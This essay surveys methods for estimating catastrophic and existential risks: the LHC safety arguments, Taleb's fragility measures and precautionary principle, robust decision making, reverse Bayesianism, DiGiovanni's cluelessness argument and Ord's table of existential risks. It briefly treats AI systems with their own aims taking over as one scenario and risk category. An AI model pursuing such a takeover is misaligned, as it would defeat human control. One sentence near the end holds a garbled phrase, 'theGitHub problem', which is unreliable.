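Giddings and Mangano's paper gives no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on the collider dispute, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> at an Oxford conference. If the argument is sound, that risk is small enough to ignore. Practically all the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, which makes *P(X|not A)* the most important number in the formula, as well as the hardest to estimate.

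Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they work backwards. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. If a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and conclude that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

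Someone could try to supply that argument by breaking the disaster into steps. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter must be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider must produce negatively charged lumps of it, and the lumps must interact with ordinary matter readily enough to grow. Giving each step a 1 in 100 chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of disaster at one in a million if the safety argument failed. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the expected number of deaths would be less than one. If each step were given an even chance instead, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 8, and the same chance of a flaw would give about 81,000 expected deaths. Little evidence shows which estimate is closer.

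Both guesses in the formula must also use the same definition of "flawed". Retractions and arithmetic errors suggest that flaws are common, but most flaws leave the main conclusion intact, as the RHIC case seems to show. If all of them count, the chance of disaster given a flaw should be low. That chance can be higher if the definition covers only errors serious enough to remove the reason for thinking the collider safe, but then fewer flaws should be expected. Combining the high figure from each approach would exaggerate the risk. Ord and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a theory or model to be adequate for the purpose instead of strictly correct, but the retraction rates they cite do not measure adequacy.

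Estimating the risk is easier when similar things have failed before. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, recalls that NASA's official estimate for the space shuttle was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. *Challenger* exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. Perlmutter (2024), a physicist who writes about expert overconfidence, adds that NASA had strong evidence against its own figure. Suppose an engineer had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the official estimate was wrong and the true risk was 1 in 100, a rate she might have taken from other rockets. Even that small doubt should have raised her overall estimate to about 1 in 9,000 per launch, 11 times NASA's. *Challenger* is a memorable example because it exploded, so it cannot show how often official estimates are wrong.

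*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares *Challenger* with decisions about advanced AI, argues that risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle, and "doing nothing" was also a choice. That is a good reason to use a rough number when a decision cannot wait, but it doesn't make the number more accurate, and the collider could have been delayed.

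### Does the formula inflate every risk?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not make everything dangerous, even though any safety argument might be wrong. Nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, for example, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. The collider is different because physicists had described specific ways that running it might cause a disaster, and no comparable ways that leaving it off might.

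A determined critic could invent a mechanism for the pencil too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this worry as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can forbid almost anything by claiming that it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. Its main answer is that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, which does not help with pencils or colliders. A better answer is that an invented mechanism with no evidence behind it should get a very low *P(X|not A)*, and the formula does not require a value of one in a thousand.

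Allowing for the chance that an estimate is wrong does not always raise a small probability. If a lottery has 10 million tickets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rigged, a ticket-holder who doesn't know whom the cheat favours still has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, because the chance is the same whether or not the draw is fair. Allowing for error raises a probability only when the event would be more likely if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues point out that when the stated risk is extremely low, almost any other value will be higher. That is usually true of safety reports, but not of the lottery.

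They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 per cent chance that one in a million is correct still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

### A number where Taleb would avoid one

Taleb also distrusts tiny calculated probabilities, and he advises people to limit what they can lose instead of relying on them. Ord and colleagues keep the calculated probability but also estimate the chance that the calculation is wrong. Taleb's advice suits an investor, but nobody can limit the loss from a destroyed planet, so following it with the LHC would mean leaving the machine switched off. The same rule would forbid any experiment for which someone could imagine a planetary disaster. People need at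 least a rough judgment of how likely these disasters are to decide which ones deserve attention.

The LHC has run safely for years, but that record cannot show whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion. The strangelet estimates also support Taleb's suspicion that such numbers can give a false impression of knowledge, because two people could use the same formula and get results that differ more than 100,000-fold. The formula is a more reliable guide to what to investigate than to the size of the risk. When the stated risk is already far below the chance that the estimate is wrong, another independent argument is more useful than a more precise estimate.

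"Not *A*" covers every way the argument could fail, including ways nobody has thought of. The trains at LEP would have belonged there. But the method can't help with a disaster nobody has imagined, because someone must first name the catastrophe and argue that it is unlikely. Physicists wrote safety reports about strangelets because other physicists had already imagined them.

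## 2012 to 2025: Rules for deciding when outcomes cannot all be listed

Taleb advises people to limit their losses instead of forecasting events. This can work even for disasters nobody has named, because people can often tell that something will break without knowing what will hit it. To follow the advice, they need to find out how much they would lose from shocks of various sizes.

### Fragility

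*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) defines something as fragile if one large shock harms it more than many small ones that add up to the same size. The Earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and a coffee cup survives them all. If harm were proportional to the strength of the shaking, the small tremors would have destroyed the cup long ago. They do almost no damage, so nearly all the danger comes from rare large earthquakes.

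The formal definition starts from a breaking point *K*. Let *s* be the average shortfall below the normal outcome, and let *ξ(K)* be the part of that average that comes from outcomes worse than *K*. Fragility is then

$$\frac{\partial \xi(K)}{\partial s},$$

the rate at which losses beyond the breaking point grow as outcomes become more variable on the bad side.

A rough test needs only three numbers. In one of Taleb and Douady's examples, a government forecasts 9 per cent unemployment and therefore a budget deficit of 200 billion. At 8 per cent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. A one-point rise therefore adds 350 billion to the deficit, while a one-point fall removes only 125 billion. If the two are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the government forecast, even though its unemployment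 forecast is right on average.

A regulator can test a bank the same way. If the bank reports what it would lose when shares fall 15 per cent, the regulator should also ask about falls of 10 and 20 per cent. If the loss grows more between 15 and 20 per cent than between 10 and 15, larger falls would probably cause disproportionately large losses. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

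The comparison can be useful even if the bank's model is poor. Taleb and Douady say that a wrong ruler cannot measure a child's height but can show whether the child is growing. They admit that the test cannot detect a variable missing from the model. They add that models usually have too many variables, not too few, but the test would still not alert planners who had left out tsunamis.

A better defence is to test the effects of each kind of harm, regardless of its cause. In 1980, planners at a port on the Cascadia coast could have asked what water 3, 4 or 5 metres above normal would do, whatever had raised it. This test would have covered a tsunami that nobody there expected. It would have missed the earthquake's shaking, which might crack the sea wall before the water arrived. Planners therefore still need a list of the kinds of harm, though it is shorter than a list of possible causes.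 They also have to test severe enough cases, because all three water levels would look harmless behind a 6-metre wall.

### Antifragility and the barbell

In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, Taleb uses the title word for things that gain from variability. Suppose a baker pays for the right to buy a tonne of wheat next year at 100 dollars. If the price is then 90, she lets the right lapse. If it is 110, the right is worth 10 dollars. If the two prices are equally likely, the right is worth 5 dollars on average. If the equally likely prices were 80 and 120 instead, the right would be worth 10 dollars on average. Wheat costs 100 dollars on average in both cases, so the right is worth more only because the price varies more.

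Taleb and Douady require an antifragile position to have limited losses as well as large possible gains. The baker's losses are limited because she can lose only what she paid. But whoever sells her the right knows that wheat prices vary and will charge accordingly, so she profits only if prices vary more than the seller expected. Other antifragile positions have no seller. For example, a laboratory that runs many cheap experiments, drops the failures and expands the successes has small losses and open-ended gains.

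Taleb and Douady's other example is natural selection, in which a volatile environment favours robust species over those that depend on particular conditions, though the species that die out do not benefit. A system can be antifragile because its parts are not, as when restaurants learn from another restaurant's bankruptcy. Humanity cannot benefit from its own extinction in this way.

The barbell is Taleb's name for an investor's mix of very safe holdings and small speculative ones, with nothing in between. It caps her losses and leaves her a chance of large gains. Suppose she has 100,000 dollars, keeps 80,000 in government debt and puts 1,000 into each of twenty new companies. If all twenty fail, she still has 80,000. If one grows fiftyfold and the rest fail, she has 130,000. The barbell limits her loss to 20 per cent because of how she divided the money. She would not have the same protection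 if she put everything into shares that had never fallen by more than 20 per cent, because they could fall further in future.

The strategy's weak point is its assumption that the safe part will keep its value. If consumer prices rise by half, her 80,000 dollars will buy only what 53,000 did before, and a government can also default. Taleb and Douady make a similar assumption when they count an insured house as robust, provided the insurer can pay. She can reduce the danger by spreading the safe part over several currencies and kinds of asset, so that no single failure ruins her. This works less well if they all fail together, and there is no safe substitute for a stable climate or the world's food crops.

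### The precautionary principle

For dangers on that scale, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the evidence. Under the milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

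Taleb and colleagues reserve their rule for ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table. They point out that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of exposures | Chance of surviving all of them |
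|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

Someone who accepts a risk of total ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and will eventually be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of this kind "as if it were inevitable".

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the risk stays the same and the exposures never stop. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the last, starting at 1 in 10,000, the risks would add up to only 1 in 5,000 over an endless series. A society could also limit its total risk. If it were willing to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin, it could take ten risks of 1 in 10,000 each and then refuse the eleventh, if it had the discipline.

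Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite harm, because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But a plan with a 1-in-a-trillion chance of ruin and a plan with a 50% chance would then both have infinite expected harm, so expected harm could not be used to choose between them. Nordhaus found the same defect in Weitzman's treatment of killer asteroids.

### Local and systemic harm

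Critics often complain that such a principle would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death does not cause others to die, and may even make them more careful. They apply the principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system.

They exempt nuclear power on a small scale under this test. A reactor accident can devastate a region, but it stays within limits that engineers have studied, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies. They don't exempt genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which people eat almost everywhere. In 2014 almost 90 per cent of the maize grown in the United States was genetically modified. They argue that traditional breeding changed crops slowly and locally, so harmful varieties died out before they could spread.

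Supporters of these crops say that banning them could cause hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging someone to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, and note that the United States was turning more than 40 per cent of its maize into fuel. That is a fair point about the total food supply, but it does little to help a farmer whose own crop fails.

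A larger gap in their case against the crops is that harm can spread without causing ruin. They use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of planting a single variety, but those potatoes were conventionally bred, and the famine, though terrible, did not threaten humanity. If a modified maize turned out to be harmful, farmers could plant something else, unless the harm had already spread to other plants or gone unnoticed for decades. Limiting how much land any one variety covers would deal with much of this danger without a ban.

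### When doing nothing also risks ruin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that a strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions, because all of them carry some risk. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers.

Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein confuses local harm with global ruin. This deals with most everyday examples, in which only one option could be ruinous, but not with cases in which every option could be. Suppose a natural danger has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of ending humanity. A proposed defence would remove that danger but carries a one-off 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity. Over a century, the risk is about 1 per cent without the defence and 0.1 per cent with it. By the survival formula, the defence is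 the better choice over any period longer than about ten years, yet the defence's proponents could never show that it was nearly certain to be safe.

Taleb and colleagues distrust such defences because interventions have side effects, and they would rather remove whatever is causing the danger. That is often wise when people have caused it, as with pollution, but nobody can remove the cause of an asteroid. They also argue that natural risks must be tiny, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years and "otherwise we would not be here". Tegmark and Bostrom faulted this reasoning in the collider reports, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The record also includes several mass extinctions, which wiped out many species without ending life.

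One way to repair the principle is to have people choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. They would then have to estimate that chance for each option, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The principle is most useful where one option is plainly riskier than the rest and people would lose little by giving it up.

One of the paper's arguments still holds. Taleb and colleagues point out that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, because a less reliable model leaves more room for an outcome far worse than it predicts. The same is true of any forecast when the worst outcomes would do much more harm than the best would do good.

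### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method that keeps the model but drops the forecast. They described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners usually estimate the most likely future and look for the best plan for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

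1. Planners and the people affected agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about.
2. A computer model runs each strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts calculate the "regret" of each strategy in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best available strategy for that future.
4. They look for what the bad cases have in common.
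5. They change the strategy to deal with those cases and run it again.

Only at the end does anyone ask how likely the remaining bad cases are. Suppose the port's planners compare three strategies in three futures. The figures are invented, and give the cost of building plus damage in millions of dollars over fifty years:

| Strategy | Seas as now | Worse storms | Great tsunami | Largest regret |
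|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 950 | 350 |
| Low wall that can be raised later, with stores on high ground | 40 | 120 | 600 | 20 |

The low wall is cheapest if the seas stay as they are, and the high wall is cheapest if storms get worse. The flexible plan never costs over 20 million dollars more than the best option. Leaving tsunamis aside, it is also the cheapest on average if the chance of worse storms is anywhere between 20 and 75 per cent, so experts who disagree about whether the chance is 30 or 60 per cent can still agree on the plan. Water managers in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts whose likelihood they could not determine.

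The model still has to include the relevant futures. In 1980 the table would have had no column for a tsunami. The planners would probably still have chosen a wall that could be raised, but nothing in the table would have justified putting stores on high ground.

A defender of the method can reply that a flexible plan is also easier to change once somebody discovers a possibility it left out. When geologists recognized the danger from the Cascadia subduction zone, a port with a wall designed to be extended could have raised it, whereas a port that had spent its whole budget on a fixed wall would have had to start again. This advantage depends on geologists recognizing the danger before a tsunami strikes.

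### Anticipation or resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more sceptical of planning. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Money spent preventing dangers that never arrive cannot be spent on those that do, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity can help with dangers that nobody predicted. He still favoured anticipation where people understood a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

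His argument depends on what share of the expected damage comes from listed disasters. Call that share *L*. Suppose a city can spend its safety budget either on prevention, which would stop half of the listed disasters, or on resilience, such as hospitals, spare power and cash reserves, which would cut the damage from any disaster by 30 per cent. Prevention removes 0.5*L* of the total expected damage and resilience removes 0.3. Prevention is better only when *L* is above 0.6, so a city that expects more than 40 per cent of its losses to come from unlisted disasters should spend the money on resilience.

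Nobody knows *L*, but a city could count how many of its losses over the past fifty years came from disasters that its plans included at the time.

Wildavsky wanted society to learn by trial and error. Taleb and colleagues also favour this as long as the mistakes stay local, but they disagree with him about new technologies whose mistakes might spread. Wildavsky feared that requiring proof of safety beforehand would leave people poorer and less able to cope, whereas Taleb and colleagues worry that nobody might survive the first serious mistake to learn from it.

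*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilization that deals well with wars, pandemics and environmental damage will be better prepared for an extinction-level threat, because it will have more resources, better foresight and practice in working together. This is plausible for threats that develop over years, but less so for one that kills everybody within days.

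A place can also be resilient to one kind of disaster and vulnerable to another. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different regions would withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and other global disasters, and found none that was resilient against all of them. Australia did best across the widest range. Isolation, growing enough food, good government and decentralization helped most often, but they can conflict. An island that closes its ports to keep out a pandemic may still need imported fuel and spare parts, and even Australia would need continued trade.

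### Layers of defence against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use both anticipation and resilience, dividing protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover if it becomes global anyway. For a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, controls on dangerous materials would be prevention, quarantine and vaccines would be response, and isolated communities would be resilience.

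A threat must get through every layer to cause extinction, so the probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-10 chance of starting, a 1-in-10 chance of then becoming global, and a 1-in-100 chance of then killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. The reference entry *Defense in depth* points out that halving the chance of getting past any one layer halves the total, whatever that chance was.

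Spreading money across the three layers can reduce risk more than spending it all on one. Suppose that halving the chance of a catastrophe getting past any one layer costs $1 million the first time and $2 million the second, because the cheapest improvements come first. Spending $3 million on one layer cuts the overall risk to a quarter of its original level, while spending $1 million on each layer cuts it to an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise conclude that investing significantly in all three is usually best.

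The layers differ in how much people need to know about the threat. Prevention normally requires someone to have identified it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "unseen" risks, in which a small group does not realize that its work is dangerous, and "latent" risks, in which a great many people unknowingly cause harm, as happened for years with asbestos. To prevent these, they suggest regular searches for new dangers, careful habits in institutions doing potentially risky work, and getting warnings to people who can act on them. These measures make people more likely to identify a danger, but they do not work on one that stays hidden.

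Resilience measures can work even if nobody knows what will cause the catastrophe. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce studied how to produce food if something blocked the sun for years, including by growing mushrooms on wood and bacteria on natural gas. These foods would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or anything else that darkened the sky, but not against a disease that killed the people growing them.

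Refuges address different dangers. A sealed shelter with years of supplies might protect its occupants from a pandemic or fallout, whether or not anybody had foreseen the source. Submarine crews and people in remote places already provide some of this protection, so a new refuge makes a difference only if the catastrophe kills all of them, spares the people inside, and leaves those survivors able to rebuild.

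As with the separate arguments for the collider's safety, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if one event can defeat several layers at once. A war could start a pandemic, close the vaccine factories and interrupt the food supply to remote islands. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly address this by urging people to reduce conditions such as bad global governance, which would weaken the defences but would not cause extinction on their own.

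### Learning of a new outcome

Most of these rules are designed to work without a complete list of outcomes. Decision theorists have also studied how a person's probabilities should change when the list grows. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this, because its method for revising an outcome's probability in light of evidence requires an existing probability, and an outcome nobody has thought of has none.

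The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. When people learn of a new outcome, they should make room for it by shrinking the old probabilities while keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose the port's planners give a 10 per cent chance to a storm flood in the next fifty years and 90 per cent to no flood. Geologists then tell them about tsunamis, and the planners give a tsunami a 10 per cent chance. The old figures shrink to 9 and 81 per cent, and no flood is still nine times as likely as a storm flood.

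The rule is sensible when the new outcome has nothing to do with the old ones. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who discuss the problem in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), object that learning of a new possibility can change how people should compare the old ones. The planners might have based their 10 per cent partly on layers of sand in a marsh, which they took for the remains of storm floods. Once they know about tsunamis, they realize that one might have left the sand, so they have less reason to expect storm floods. They might now give 5 per cent to a storm flood and 85 per cent to no flood, which makes no flood 17 times as likely as a storm flood, up from nine times.

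Defenders of Karni and Vierø's rule can say that the planners did two things, adding an outcome and then reinterpreting their evidence, and that the rule covers only the first. This defense works, but it makes the rule less useful, because new possibilities often change how old evidence should be interpreted. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get, which in this case the planners learned from geologists.

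A person may also suspect that the list is incomplete before learning what is missing. Karni and Vierø extended their theory to this case in 2017, and Steele and Stefánsson discuss it too. One approach is to add a catch-all category for everything not on the list, and use past surprises to estimate how bad it is likely to be. If three of the last ten harbour projects ran into problems that nobody had listed, at an average cost of 20 million dollars each, the planners could add 6 million to the expected cost of the next one. This rule works well for harbours, but there is no comparable set of past cases for decisions that might affect the whole future of humanity.

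### Should altruists suspend judgment?

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni built on this in a 2025 series of essays for impartial altruists, people who try to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He argued that they are unaware of so many consequences of their actions that impartial altruism alone gives them no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

In *Cluelessness*, his later summary of the argument, he asks what would justify preferring action A to action B. According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, he answers that people would need grounds to think that idealized agents, who could add up all the consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value. Since real people cannot list those consequences, he thinks they should represent their beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A is then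 better than B only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and B under others, the two actions are incomparable.

DiGiovanni's own example is research on keeping control of advanced AI systems. In one version, the research changes the chances of four long-term futures:

| Future | Change in its chance, in percentage points | Value of the future |
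|---|---|---|
| AI systems with their own aims take over | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans stay in control | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Malevolent humans stay in control | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its value and adding the results gives +0.0058, so the research does good. If the future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the total is −0.0122 and the research does harm. DiGiovanni thinks that both values are defensible and that nobody has a principled way to choose between or average them.

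With the other figures fixed, the research switches from doing harm to doing good when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the future run by AI systems. Anyone confident that it is worth more than that should favour the research. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore depends on how wide a range of values a reasonable person has to allow, and he calls the figures wild guesses. A wide enough range will make any two actions incomparable, so he has to show that narrower ranges are unjustified.

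The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that effects on the far future matter most, treat unawareness much like any other lack of information. They say people can put possibilities they have not thought of into a catch-all category and act on their best estimate. They grant that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never considered science. They think this person lacked information, but that acting on the best available estimate was not irrational.

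DiGiovanni replies that this leaves open what value to give the catch-all category. He rejects the assumption that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because people do not discover possibilities at random. They notice those that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they have missed could be better or worse overall than the ones they know.

Critics can answer that if many people have searched hard for ways a plan could backfire and have found only far-fetched ones, that is some evidence that it will not. The strength of this evidence depends on how well such searches have worked before, and scientists were wrong about Cascadia for years.

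"A challenge to Premise 1" notes that DiGiovanni's own standard lets people reach the idealized agents' verdict indirectly. A patient who doesn't know how a drug works can still have good grounds to think a fully informed doctor would recommend it. But the patient can rely on the results of earlier treatments, and it is harder to identify comparable evidence about the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

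Another objection is that the argument would undermine ordinary predictions too, since people are unaware of countless details in those. A die can come to rest in endless different positions, but a gambler cares only which of six faces is on top, so the missing details do not matter. DiGiovanni accepts ordinary predictions for this reason. He thinks an impartial altruist's position is different because every effect on anyone's welfare counts.

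He also does not tell people to do nothing, since that too has consequences they cannot list. They may still have other reasons to act, such as duties to particular people. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) opened an essay competition for critics of the argument, with a prize of up to 50,000 dollars for an original solution or a decisive critique.

One way to avoid this problem is to stop trying to count every consequence for all time. A port's planners are responsible for a town over several decades, so they can compare sea walls without asking how each would affect the distant future. Most of DiGiovanni's argument would also not apply to altruists who judged a project by its foreseeable effects on people in the next century, but they would have to explain why later generations count for less in their decisions.

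## 2020: Ord's estimate of unforeseen existential risk

Nobody can use past cases to estimate the probability of a catch-all category for the end of humanity. But *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts existential risks into four classes and lists "something unforeseen" in each, though it gives no probability for it. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. After a "crunch", people survive but can never develop much further. A "shriek" produces an advanced civilization that achieves very little of what would have been worth having, and in a "whimper" such a civilization gradually loses whatever people value.

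Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Unforeseen dangers came seventh of eleven, behind nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence but ahead of natural disease and asteroids. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He left off the list dangers he had considered and judged too unlikely to end humanity, such as supervolcanoes, and did not count them in the unforeseen category.

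### Ord's table

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave the unforeseen a number. He estimated the chance that each kind of danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
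| Nuclear war, climate change, other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI means, roughly, systems whose aims conflict with human values. The "other" row covers named dangers, including nanotechnology, permanent dystopia and radical scientific experiments, so the collider would belong there. Only the "unforeseen" row is a catch-all. Any row can include an inescapable dystopia as well as extinction or permanent collapse.

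Ord's estimates for the separate risks add up to 19 per cent, or 18 per cent if the risks are independent, close to his total of 1 in 6. On his figures, something nobody has thought of is about 11 times as likely to ruin humanity as nuclear war, climate change and all other environmental damage combined. Fodor (2020), in a critical review of the book, points out that most of the risk beyond AI and engineered pandemics comes from the unforeseen and "other" categories. These make up about 94 per cent of that remainder.

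Ord warns that the figures show only the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the unforeseen row, that means a range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he called the numbers subjective and said the book would not compel anyone to accept them. He published them because a word like "serious" could describe a risk of one in a million as well as a much higher one. The figures also assume that people will respond to the dangers. If the world kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

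### The list that scientists would have made in 1930

Ord's main argument for a large catch-all is a thought experiment. Suppose someone had asked leading scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. Ord thinks they would have missed most of those in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Genetic engineering dates from the 1960s, by his account, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s. The idea that people might warm the planet goes back to 1896, but it gained little support before the 1960s.

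Novelists and playwrights had done rather better. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and artificial workers exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* The scientists of 1930 therefore had at least a rough concept of two of the dangers they would have left out. But Wells had also written about an invasion from Mars, and a committee would have had trouble telling which of his stories to take seriously. Even specialists close to a discovery could misjudge it. Enrico Fermi told colleagues in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", but he was running the first reactor within four years.

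The thought experiment is strong evidence that such lists are incomplete, but weaker evidence about how much danger they leave out, because that also depends on how likely the missing items are to end in catastrophe. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 for the coming century, so a list that left out a danger of that size would have missed a risk about 33 times smaller than the 1 in 30 he gives for unforeseen risks. The argument supports a figure like 1 in 30 only if AI and engineered pandemics are about as dangerous as he thinks, and his figures for those are also estimates.

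Bostrom's 2002 paper holds up much better. It mentions nearly every danger in Ord's table, and the two that Ord rates highest were fourth and fifth among Bostrom's bangs. Eighteen years is a short test, and Ord worked at the institute that Bostrom directed, so their lists should overlap. Still, people in 2002 were looking for existential risks, which hardly anyone was doing in 1930, so they should have missed fewer.

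Ord sees no particular sign that new risks are running out. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that they would start arising "at an ever greater pace".

### Natural dangers that nobody has discovered

Ord's table has no row for unforeseen natural risks because humanity's long survival already limits them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the species in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be

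$$0.99^{2000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 1 in 540 million. The true risk must be much lower than 1 per cent.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall worked this out in detail in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019). Humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years if the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, and a 1 in 10 chance if it were 1 in 87,000. They concluded that the background risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century. Using the record of the genus *Homo*, which is about ten times older than our species, makes the probable limit ten times lower.

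The calculation needs no list of dangers, so it covers natural processes that science has yet to discover as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Like Taleb's turkey, it treats a long record of survival as evidence of safety. The turkey was wrong because the farmer was waiting for it to grow before killing it, whereas asteroid impacts and eruptions don't depend on how long humanity has survived. The past is therefore a fair guide to these risks as long as their frequency stays roughly the same.

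Survivors can still misread their own record, as in the collider reports, and Bostrom had warned of this in 2002. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues examined theGitHub problem and thought it unlikely to change their limits much. One reason to agree is that people could have wondered about natural extinctions after 20,000 years as easily as after 200,000. If natural extinctions were common, most people who wondered about them would belong to a young species.

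The same reasoning puts almost no limit on the risk from technology. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, this record shows only that the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is probably below about 1 in 36, and a risk that high would make extinction about 94 per cent likely over a century. For a technology that nobody has invented, there is no record at all. Natural pandemics fall in between, because air travel spreads diseases faster than our ancestors could, but modern medicine is much better at fighting them.

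### Drawing inventions from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning both beneficial and harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

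Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Governments could hardly have banned all three, and a few people in any large population would have used the bomb. Physicists could not have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make until they had done the research.

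The rule that gave even odds on a thousand more white swans can also be applied to the urn. After *n* harmless draws, the chance that at least one of the next *m* is black is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

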